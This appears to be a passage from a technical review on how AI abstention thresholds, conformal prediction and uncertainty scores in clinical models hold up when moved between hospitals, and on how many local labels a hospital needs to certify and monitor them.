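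The Boston results show that population shift can also occur inside one hospital. With a single cut-off, the gaps between care units were 5.8 to 8.3 points, larger than the pooled gaps in eICU. This difference doesn't show that wards differ more than hospitals, because the researchers tested one care unit at a time, so errors in different units couldn't cancel out.

### Good averages and missed deaths

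Coverage, the share of patients whose prediction set contains the true outcome, can be high overall but low for the patients who matter most. You et al. used boosted trees with two cut-offs, and their sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of eICU patients but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a model could reach almost 90% coverage by predicting survival for everyone.

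The low coverage of deaths depends on the scale of the predicted risks, not on how well the model ranks patients. When the researchers multiplied the predicted odds of death by four and set the cut-offs again, coverage of deaths rose to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by four, it fell to 2.4%. Neither change affected the ranking of patients or the AUROC, and overall coverage barely changed. Setting cut-offs by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but for 63.7% of patients the sets then contained both "death" and "survival", which is of no use to a doctor.

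Lechuga López (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that identify several conditions at once from intensive-care data. Withholding the most uncertain predictions could substantially reduce performance, because the models were often uncertain about correct predictions and confident about incorrect ones, particularly for conditions with few examples in the data. Common summary measures obscured this problem. Hospitals that see many patients with such conditions would be most at risk from these errors.

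### A kidney-disease model moved from India to Boston

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a much larger failure. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using the records of 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. The target was for the models' conformal sets to contain the right label for 90% of patients. On held-out patients from the same data, the sets did so for 80% to 98%, and all five models had a perfect AUROC of 1.00. On 97 patients from Boston, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, close to guessing, and the sets contained the right label for 21% to 25% of patients.

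The share of patients with the disease fell from 62.5% in India to 23.7% in Boston, but this explains little of the drop in coverage. Suppose each model's sets covered sick patients as often in Boston as in India, and healthy patients as often too. Even in the worst case, where all the misses in India were among healthy patients, coverage would fall only to about 60% for logistic regression and to between 83% and 97% for the other four models. The rest of the drop, to 25% or less, must have other causes.

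Differences in the inputs are one likely cause. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled in each one with a typical value from the Indian training data, the same for every patient. Other inputs may have measured different things in the two datasets. The Indian dataset grades albumin in urine from 0 to 5, but the Boston values apparently came from blood tests, where about 3.5 to 5 grams per decilitre is normal. A model could therefore have treated a healthy result as a sign of severe kidney damage.

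The Indian and Boston data also defined the disease differently. The Indian records supplied a diagnosis, while the Boston label came from a formula based mainly on creatinine, a substance that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Doctors normally require reduced kidney function to last for three months before they call it chronic, but the Boston creatinine values came from one hospital admission, so some of those patients may have had only a temporary problem.

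Creatinine, which largely determines the label, was also one of the models' inputs. A model that has this number and still can't rank patients better than chance is probably processing its inputs incorrectly. Logistic regression was right for 23.7% of patients, exactly the share who had the disease, so it seems to have labelled everyone as sick.

Eniolade calls the experiment a stress test and warns against reading it as an estimate of clinical performance. We therefore can't use it to estimate how far coverage would fall between two hospitals that record the same things in the same way. It does show that a system can fail without abstaining. If a system withheld its answer whenever the set contained two labels or none, logistic regression would have answered for all 97 patients. Boosted trees would have abstained on about half and been right on about half of the rest.

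### Abstaining on images from an unseen hospital

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested abstention more directly on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer. The test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. As in most of the studies above, the model was a classifier.

The model's accuracy at each answer rate was compared with the accuracy it would have under an ideal score, which ranks every right answer ahead of every wrong one. With an ideal score, a model that is right on 80% of images makes no errors until it answers more than 80% of them. At an answer rate of 90%, its accuracy is 80/90, or 89%. The gap between ideal and actual accuracy is the accuracy lost when the model withholds right answers and gives wrong ones instead.

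Accuracy was further below the ideal on images from the new hospital system, and also on other data that the researchers had artificially distorted. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer selected the easy cases and that the models became confident in wrong predictions.

That conclusion is plausible, but a higher error rate can also widen the distance by itself. In the earlier example, the distance grows from 7.7 to 9.1 points when the share of wrong answers doubles from 20% to 40% and the AUROC stays at 0.80. We would need the AUROC at both hospital systems to know how much the ranking had deteriorated.

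The paper also proves that if the ranking has failed at a new hospital, recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order can't repair it. The hospital needs a different score or a different model.

### Models that give the same answer at every hospital

Models that write text can have very different error rates at different hospitals. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on X-rays from a Boston intensive-care population, a US outpatient population and a Spanish hospital. The models judged whether each of six findings, such as a collapsed lung, was present. The researchers took one answer per question with no randomness, so they could not measure disagreement between samples.

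One model, CheXagent, missed between 8% and 44% of the positive cases in the Boston data, depending on the finding. In the Spanish data, it missed every positive case for five of the six findings. Labelling may account for part of this gap, since a different automatic system labelled each collection. But labelling can't easily explain all of it, because two models tested on the same images and labels shared only 6 of the 17 significant differences in false alarms between hospitals.

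LLaVA-Med, another of the models, shows how consistent answers can mislead. When asked to describe all six findings, it never reported one as present in 60,070 judgments, but it always said yes when asked about each finding separately. If it behaved this way in every sample, its semantic entropy would be zero at all three hospitals, and any threshold would accept its answers. A model that always says "absent" would be right at least 90% of the time on every finding in the outpatient and Spanish data, but between 3% and 81% of the time in the Boston data.

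The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of hospital. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) used a different set of questions about the Spanish images, and the right answer to 81% of them was "yes". A model that always said "yes" would score 81% on those questions, about 50% on that paper's Boston questions, and less than 10% on Yu and colleagues' Spanish questions.

### When only some patients have a known outcome

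Hospitals usually learn the truth only about patients they test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It can bias any check of a threshold, because doctors don't choose patients for testing at random.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions about urinary infections at hospital A, and only a laboratory culture can show whether the recommended drug was right. Doctors culture 80% of the 200 complicated infections and 10% of the 800 simple ones. The system's answers are wrong for 20% of the complicated infections and 5% of the simple ones. That is 40 wrong answers in each group, so the true selective risk is 80/1,000, or 8%. But the hospital has results for only 160 complicated cases, with 32 wrong answers, and 80 simple ones, with four wrong answers, so the measured selective risk is 36/240, or 15%.

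The hospital can correct this by dividing each result by the chance that a doctor ordered the test. The 32 errors then count as 40, and the four also count as 40, which gives 8% again.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this correction with one for a change in the patient population. Let p_A(x) and p_B(x) be how common patients of type x are at each hospital, and π(x) the chance that A tests them. D is 1 for a tested patient and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

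Risk at B = average over A's patients of [p_B(x) / p_A(x)] × [D / π(x)] × L

If half the infections at hospital B are complicated and each type has the same error rate as at A, the true selective risk at B is 12.5%. The table shows what hospital B would estimate from A's results.

| Correction | Estimated selective risk at B |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0% |
| Patient mix only | 18.3% |
| Testing only | 8.0% |
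| Patient mix and testing | 12.5% |

Correcting for only one of the two problems can be worse than correcting for neither, as it is here. Ulichney and Coston found similar errors in experiments with eICU data. They trained a model on patients from one hospital and estimated its error at three others, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. At all three, their method of correcting for both problems had the least bias, and a method that ignored selective testing overestimated the error.

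They then used real laboratory results, such as blood markers of heart damage, which existed only if a doctor had ordered the test. For some outcomes and hospitals, the uncorrected estimate of error was well below the combined one. Nobody knows which was right, because the untested patients have no results. The two corrections assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to test and the outcome. If doctors order cultures for patients because they look unwell, and nobody writes that down, the estimate will still be biased.

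An abstaining system can itself create a selective-label problem. Ulichney and Coston note that a prediction tool can influence which patients get follow-up tests. A doctor may order a test if the system withholds an answer, but consider it unnecessary if the system answers confidently. The hospital would then collect most of its evidence on questions the system didn't answer, while selective risk depends only on the questions it did answer.

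### Free-text records and the meaning of "wrong"

An uncertainty score may detect one kind of error and miss another, even at the same hospital. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, had a language model read heart scan reports and record how narrow each artery was. Their uncertainty score measured how close the probabilities of the two most likely tokens were at the model's least certain point.

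The model's reading of the reports matched that of radiologists for 967 of 1,077 arteries. Adding the uncertainty score to basic clinical information improved the AUROC for detecting misread reports by 0.06. It improved the AUROC for detecting disagreement with invasive angiography, a later and more reliable test, by only 0.01, which could be due to chance. Among the 138 arteries with both kinds of check, the scan and angiogram results differed for 42, and the model had read the report correctly for 38 of those. In those 38 cases, the error was already in the report or the scan, so uncertainty about how to read the text was unlikely to reveal it.

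This study also has selective labels, because only 847 of about 7,300 eligible patients had angiography within 90 days. Patients whose scans looked normal rarely need it, so the results provide little evidence about how often a reassuring report was wrong.

The rule for marking answers correct can also change how well an uncertainty score appears to perform. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models* (2026) used patient records from Boston and Stanford and found that the choice of rule changed AUROC by up to 0.146 and reversed the ranking of uncertainty methods. Model judges sometimes accepted invalid or uncertain predictions. Two hospitals that mark the same answers differently could therefore choose different abstention thresholds, even with identical patients.

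Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, studied the kind of records that hospitals keep, with the same fact scattered across notes, reports and billing entries. Two Claude models answered questions for national heart registries, with an instruction to decline when not confident. Trained staff had already answered the same questions, and two staff members agreed with each other about 98% of the time.

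The models declined only 43 of 4,214 questions, or 1%, and about 10% of the answers they gave were wrong. Even if they would have answered all 43 wrongly, declining them lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point. Accuracy averaged 96% for questions about whether a patient received a drug or had a particular event, but 62% for questions about when something happened, of which the models declined 4.9%. On one question that required clinical judgement, the reason for a patient's visit to the heart catheter laboratory, they answered for all 25 patients and were right for three.

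Easy questions also raised the overall accuracy. It was 89.6% across all answers but 84.0% when each of the 232 questions counted equally, because the easy questions applied to more patients. The same models would probably have a higher error rate on a registry with more questions about timing or clinical judgement.

All 4,214 answers in the study by Matheson and colleagues concern 25 patients at one centre, although they describe it as multi-site. The other centre supplied three patients for a pilot with a different registry, so the study can't show how performance changes between hospitals. Two of the researchers work for the company that ran the study. The results are evidence against relying on a model to decide when to abstain, but the study didn't test an external threshold. Sampling might have caught some of the timing errors, but only if the models had picked different timestamps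 on different attempts.

### Which failures should carry over to free text

Cancellation between hospitals should affect free-text answers as much as predictions of death, because it results from averaging, whatever the type of model. A higher error rate at the second hospital should also affect both equally, because the formula for selective risk applies to any score.

Selective labels will probably be a bigger problem for free text. Hospitals record whether every patient left alive, but somebody has to judge afterwards whether each piece of advice was right. People are likely to review the cases in which something went wrong, so advice that harmed no one, or whose harm nobody noticed, may never get a label.

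A language model is less likely to fail as completely as the kidney-disease model did. That model needed each number in a fixed place and could not detect when a number meant something else. A language model can read a test's name and unit in the record and handle a different layout. It is still vulnerable when the information is missing, because it may make the same plausible assumption in every sample. It is equally vulnerable to a change in definitions, such as a different drug list or different coding rules.

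It is harder to say whether the deterioration on Camelyon17 would carry over to language models. Tissue images can vary between hospitals in colour and quality, which can cause errors in an image model even when the diagnosis is the same. Abbreviations and note templates might have a similar effect on a language model, but a wide range of training text probably includes many of them. Semantic entropy thresholds transferred fairly well between trivia and arithmetic in Bakman and colleagues' experiments, which is mildly encouraging. However, those questions had one agreed answer and no missing records, so the result may not hold for clinical notes.

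## What a hospital gains by labelling its own cases

Labelled answers from hospital B can reveal that its drug list puts fosfomycin first, which its scores can't. The simplest use of these labels is to test a threshold that B has already fixed. Suppose B's staff check n of the answers that the threshold accepts and find no errors. If selective risk were 10%, the chance of that result would be 0.9^n, which drops below 5% at n = 29. So 29 accepted answers without an error show with 95% confidence that selective risk is at most 10%. A limit of 20% requires 14 answers, and a limit of 5% requires 59.

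With real scores, some errors get past the threshold, and each one raises the number of answers needed. Choosing among many thresholds also raises it, because the one that looks best out of 100 may do so by luck. To account for this, the last column of the table divides the 5% chance of a mistake equally among 100 thresholds.

| Limit on selective risk | No errors | One error | Two errors | No errors, choice of 100 thresholds |
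|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 149 |

All of these totals are minimums. If the true risk is 5%, a hospital needs about 180 accepted answers to have an 80% chance of showing that the risk is below 10%, even with a single threshold. Withheld answers don't count towards these totals, so a hospital that tests one fixed threshold can save work by labelling only the accepted answers.

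Testing many thresholds normally requires more labelled examples, but testing them in a fixed order, as Learn then Test allows, avoids most of that increase. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, measured the effect on software that sorts requests to a voice assistant. With a simple statistical bound, 100 thresholds and 90% confidence, showing that a 10% error limit is met takes at least 346 error-free examples if the correction for multiple tests is split among the thresholds, but 116 if they are tested in a fixed order. On one set of 1,102 requests, the fixed order raised the share that the system could answer from 73.8% to 94.0%. The limit applied to wrong answers as a share of all requests, which is easier to meet than the same limit on selective risk.

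Basu also used another site's labels to reduce the number needed locally. The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the risk is too high, and the other site's error rate sets the size of the early bets. If the two sites differ, the bets are poor and the test needs more local labels, but the guarantee for the new site still holds. With 134 local examples, this method certified a threshold at which the model answered 18.5% of requests at the 10% limit. The two collections shared many kinds of request, so hospitals with less overlap might need more local labels.

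### Three ways to use a label budget

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, studied what can be certified with local labels when models answer questions about medical images. They tested nine confidence scores on five open-weight models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, going by the models' names. Two scores come from token probabilities, three from asking the model again, and four from probes of its internal numbers. None is semantic entropy, but the closest averages the model's confidence over the original question and ten rewordings.

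Three benchmarks stand in for hospitals. SLAKE has questions in English and Chinese about CT, MRI and X-ray images, PATH-VQA covers pathology, and GMAI-MMBench has multiple-choice questions from many specialties. The researchers had trained the probes on everyday photographs, so switching to medical images is probably a bigger change than switching between two hospitals. They used half of each benchmark for the "local" labels and the other half as future questions. They used GPT-5-mini to judge which answers were right.

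They compared three policies:

- Accept every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, using no labels.
- Use all the labels to certify a threshold for the existing score.
- Use half the labels to retrain the probe and the other half to certify a threshold for it.

For the two best probes, more than 20% of the answers accepted at a fixed threshold of 0.8 were wrong in 12 of the 28 cases where any were accepted. With one probe and the model InternVL3.5-14B, 4% of accepted answers were wrong on SLAKE, 21% on GMAI-MMBench and 35% on PATH-VQA. From SLAKE to PATH-VQA, the odds of a wrong answer rose 3.4-fold across all answers but about 12-fold among accepted ones. The probe must therefore also have been worse at separating right from wrong answers on PATH-VQA, although the SLAKE figure depends on only three wrong answers. *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography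 classification* also advises against a universal threshold, because a threshold of 0.5 gave many false alarms on film images even where the ranking was adequate.

With a 20% limit on error, using all 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions to set the threshold for a probe called BICR certified 6.8% of answers. Using some of those labels to retrain the probe and the rest to set the threshold certified 37.6%. The best score without retraining was the average entropy of the model's token probabilities, which certified 11.3%. On PATH-VQA, no score could be certified without retraining, regardless of the number of labels, while the retrained BICR certified 11.4% of answers with 2,500 labels.

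These percentages come from setting one threshold for all five models' answers together, which no hospital would do. Part of the improvement comes from putting the models' scores on a common scale. Rescaling the original BICR scores for each model, without retraining, raised the certified share from 6.8% to 15.0%. The table shows, for each model separately, the percentage of SLAKE answers that a certified threshold accepted. Each figure averages five random draws of labels, and a draw that certified no threshold counts as zero.

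| Model | Accuracy | 250 labels, threshold only | 250 labels, split | 500 labels, threshold only | 500 labels, split | 1,000 labels, threshold only | 1,000 labels, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72% | 4 | 11 | 6 | 43 | 31 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 30 | 0 | 49 | 5 | 54 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 6 | 0 | 15 | 19 | 38 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 52% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
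| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 48% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Threshold-only calibration works better than splitting the labels between retraining the score and setting the threshold when the existing score is already good and labels are scarce. For Qwen with 500 labels, threshold-only calibration certified 49% of answers, while splitting the labels certified 5%. This is mostly because splitting leaves fewer labels for certification. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong, certifying a 20% limit by the paper's method takes roughly 190 accepted answers, which is 38% of 500 labels but 76% of the 250 left after retraining. Using a quarter of the labels for retraining instead of half helped at this budget, raising the share certified across all five models from 9.8% to 14.5%.

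With 1,000 labels, retraining was better for most models that could be certified. No policy helped LLaVA, which got more than half the questions wrong. A hospital can't know in advance which policy suits its model, but both policies use the same labels, so it can try both as long as it counts all the thresholds it tries as part of one test.

Retraining partly teaches the probe which kinds of question the model gets right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the wording of the questions, without the image or the answer. On SLAKE it had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.695 for the original probe and 0.835 for the retrained one. It certified 13.3% of answers by itself and 29.2% when combined with the original probe's score. On the other two benchmarks, the combination certified at most 1%, so learning which questions are hard is not always enough. A hospital that gets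 only text from its model could still train such a classifier and combine it with discrete semantic entropy, though that combination is untested here.

### Why a 5% limit was out of reach

Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not certify a 5% limit in any of 462 combinations of model, score, benchmark and budget. At 10%, they certified thresholds for a few single models, mostly on SLAKE. They certified a threshold for the five models together in only one draw, which had an uneven split of labels.

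Part of this failure comes from having too few labels. Their test allows for 100 thresholds and is slightly more cautious than the one in the first table, so certifying a 5% limit takes at least 168 accepted answers, even with no errors. For Qwen on SLAKE, the fixed cut of 0.8 accepted 161 test answers, of which four were wrong, an error rate of 2.5%. If that is the true rate, certifying a 5% limit with this test takes about 850 accepted answers. The cut accepts only 15% of questions, so the hospital would have to label about 5,500.

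A hospital that fixed this one threshold in advance would need to label about 240 accepted answers and none of the withheld ones. It could choose the threshold using a small set of older cases and keep nearly all its new labels for the test. A poor choice could fail the test, and a hospital that then tried a second threshold on the same labels would have to correct for both attempts.

Skipping the statistical correction to save labels is risky. When the researchers chose the most lenient threshold with an observed error rate of at most 20%, its error rate on the test questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. A certified threshold exceeded 20% in one of 210 cases. The uncorrected rule fails about half the time because it picks a threshold with an observed error rate so close to the limit that a small sampling error can put the true rate above it.

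### Which cases to label

Several labels on the same question can provide less information than the same number of labels on different questions. In the comparison that pools five models, each SLAKE question has five answers, and a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the others. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated these answers as independent, the original BICR probe appeared to certify 26.9% of answers at the 20% error limit. Counting each question once reduced this to 6.0%. On the test questions, the first, more lenient threshold exceeded the limit, with an error rate of 20.9% averaged over questions, compared with 9.1% for the stricter threshold.

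Counting each question separately still overstates the evidence if the hospital wants a guarantee for new images. SLAKE has only 180 images, with nearly 12 questions about each, and every test image also appears among the labelled cases. When each image was counted once, none of the nine original scores certified anything on SLAKE, while the retrained BICR still reached 30.6%.

Errors on questions about the same patient tend to be correlated, so each additional label from that patient adds less information. To estimate the equivalent number of independent labels, a standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per patient and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ten questions per patient and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 labels give about as much information as 360 independent ones. A hospital therefore learns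 more by labelling one question from each of many patients than many questions from a few.

Random sampling can also leave too few cases from a small group. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines this problem for conformal sets with a separate cut-off for each class. In its experiments, a 90% chance of finding enough cases of every class required a random sample 1.5 times the size calculated from the rarest class's share. A conformal cut-off with 90% coverage needs at least nine labelled cases. If transplant questions are 2% of the total, a hospital would have to label 450 random questions on average to find nine, and about 675 to be reasonably sure of finding them. If it selects transplant questions deliberately, it needs only nine labels for that cut-off, but it can't then treat the combined sample as representative of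 all its questions.

### When a small local test misleads

A local test that is too small can be worse than no test. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, studied a mathematical correction to the embeddings that software uses to find relevant patient records, which improves the search in some systems and worsens it in others. The study was about deciding whether to apply the correction at a given site, not when to withhold an answer.

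Mikkelsen measured the correction's effect on 13 search configurations, using 100 emergency notes from a hospital in San Francisco and 100 discharge summaries from one in Boston. Mikkelsen then used smaller samples of the same documents as the local test. The table shows how often these tests agreed with the result from all 100 documents. Sensitivity is the share of helpful corrections that the test identified as helpful, and specificity is the share of harmful ones that it identified as harmful.

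| Documents | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.691 | 0.328 |
| 20 | 0.862 | 0.568 |
| 30 | 0.930 | 0.696 |
| 50 | 0.979 | 0.862 |
| 75 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

With ten documents, the test approved about two-thirds of the harmful corrections, whereas a coin toss would have approved about half. Random noise alone would not normally push specificity below 0.5. Mikkelsen suggests that ten documents probably contain too little information to fit the correction. Each embedding has 768 dimensions, but ten documents can show variation in only nine directions. A hospital that retrains a confidence score on very few answers could get a similarly poor fit.

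Seventy-five documents should not be treated as a general minimum. A sample of 75 from a collection of 100 tends to agree with the whole collection because it contains most of the same documents. Mikkelsen also warns that the experiment used the same documents to fit the correction and to measure its effect, so it can't show how many documents each step needs.

Whether the correction helps may depend on details that suppliers seldom publish. It helped one embedding model on extracts from notes but reduced its accuracy on longer passages from the same notes. None of 55 published systems for searching clinical records had been tested with the correction, and 27 used commercial embeddings with undisclosed properties. A hospital could not have learned from those publications whether the correction would help.

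### Detecting a change without labels

Once a threshold is in use, monitoring questions and answers for changes takes a hospital much less work than labelling them. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case where monitoring worked at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model to predict hospital admissions. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a change in the results of a common blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. Staff traced it to a new test kit the laboratory had introduced that March. This model predicts risk from structured data, however, and a change in the wording of free-text questions would be harder to trace to one cause.

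An alarm like this doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that a model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one outside site, but it also explains that measures of input change pick up harmless differences in scanners and staining. The sensible response is therefore to label some recent cases.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested several detectors on small language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They ran the detectors on streams of 200 familiar questions followed by 200 from a changed population. Checking each question for an unusual hidden state caught 97% to 98% of the streams that moved to a new subject, usually within about 12 questions. But it missed nearly every stream in which only the mix of correct answers changed, because each question still looked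 familiar. Every detector that used the model's confidence also missed nearly all of these streams.

Comparing how often the model chose each option with how often it had done so in the past caught 95% to 99% of those streams, after about 36 questions. It also raised a false alarm on 6% to 10% of unchanged streams, above the 5% target. To use this method on free-text answers, a hospital would first have to sort them into categories, such as the drug recommended.

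Neither kind of detector would flag hospital B's different drug list, because it changes only the correct answer. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* shows the same problem using pairs of populations with identical unlabelled data but different true labels. In all 180 comparisons, label-free methods produced the same output for both populations, so they could not be right for both.

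A model judge can reduce the number of cases doctors need to label, but they still need to label some. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a small set of true labels to correct the bias in a large set of labels made by a model. Suppose a judge marks 6% of 5,000 accepted answers as wrong. Doctors check a random 200 of the 5,000 and find 11% wrong, while the judge marked 7% of the same 200 as wrong. Adding the four-point difference to the judge's 6% gives a corrected estimate of 10%. If the judge lacks information about B's drug list, the doctors' labels also correct for the errors this causes. The number of labels needed depends on how closely the judge agrees with the doctors, since frequent disagreement makes the correction imprecise.

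### Updating a threshold over time

Without new labels, a hospital can prepare for change by choosing a stricter threshold. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds to keep selective risk within 10% on familiar questions and two other collections. They then applied these thresholds to nine new or altered collections, using three trained versions of each model, for 27 tests per model. With the model's highest option probability as the score, selective risk exceeded 10% in 15 tests for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 5 for a 4-billion-parameter model. A score that also used the margin between the top two options and the number of options reduced these counts to 5 and 3.

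The most reliable rule was to certify one threshold on familiar questions and another on the other two collections, then apply the stricter one everywhere. With a score that also included a format check and, for the smaller model only, a consistency check, this rule exceeded the limit in three of 27 tests for the smaller model and two for the larger. It lowered the larger model's answer rate by about seven percentage points compared with the system's normal rule. Saeed and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. A supplier could do the same by certifying thresholds at two or more hospitals and giving new customers the strictest one.

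Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm was less dependable. On general-knowledge exam questions, it reduced the share of streams that exceeded the 10% limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. The models gave many of their wrong answers to these questions with high confidence.

Saeed and colleagues also retrained the models on new collections and certified new thresholds on 160 labelled questions from each. On one collection, the larger model then answered 67% of questions with 3.5% wrong. On a set of financial news topics, it answered 22 of 300 questions and got six of those wrong. They call certification on so few cases fragile. At a 5% limit, with the original calibration sets of several hundred questions, their full system found no useful threshold in five of six runs and withheld every answer, even on familiar questions.

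A hospital can also adjust the threshold continuously as labels arrive. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested this on models that produce structured text, such as database records. In 14 of 16 moves between datasets, both a fixed threshold and one that adapted to observed errors missed their target error rate. A monitor that kept testing every threshold, and withheld all answers when none passed, never missed the target. Where the target was achievable, this monitor answered 65% to 97% of inputs, though one of the targets allowed 40% of outputs to be wrong.

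The successful monitor received labels for answers the system withheld from doctors as well as for those it gave. The paper proves that this is necessary for a guarantee against every possible shift. If only the given answers are labelled, then once the system stops answering, there are no new labels to show whether it is safe to start again. Hospitals would therefore have to keep checking a sample of the withheld answers as well as the answers doctors use.
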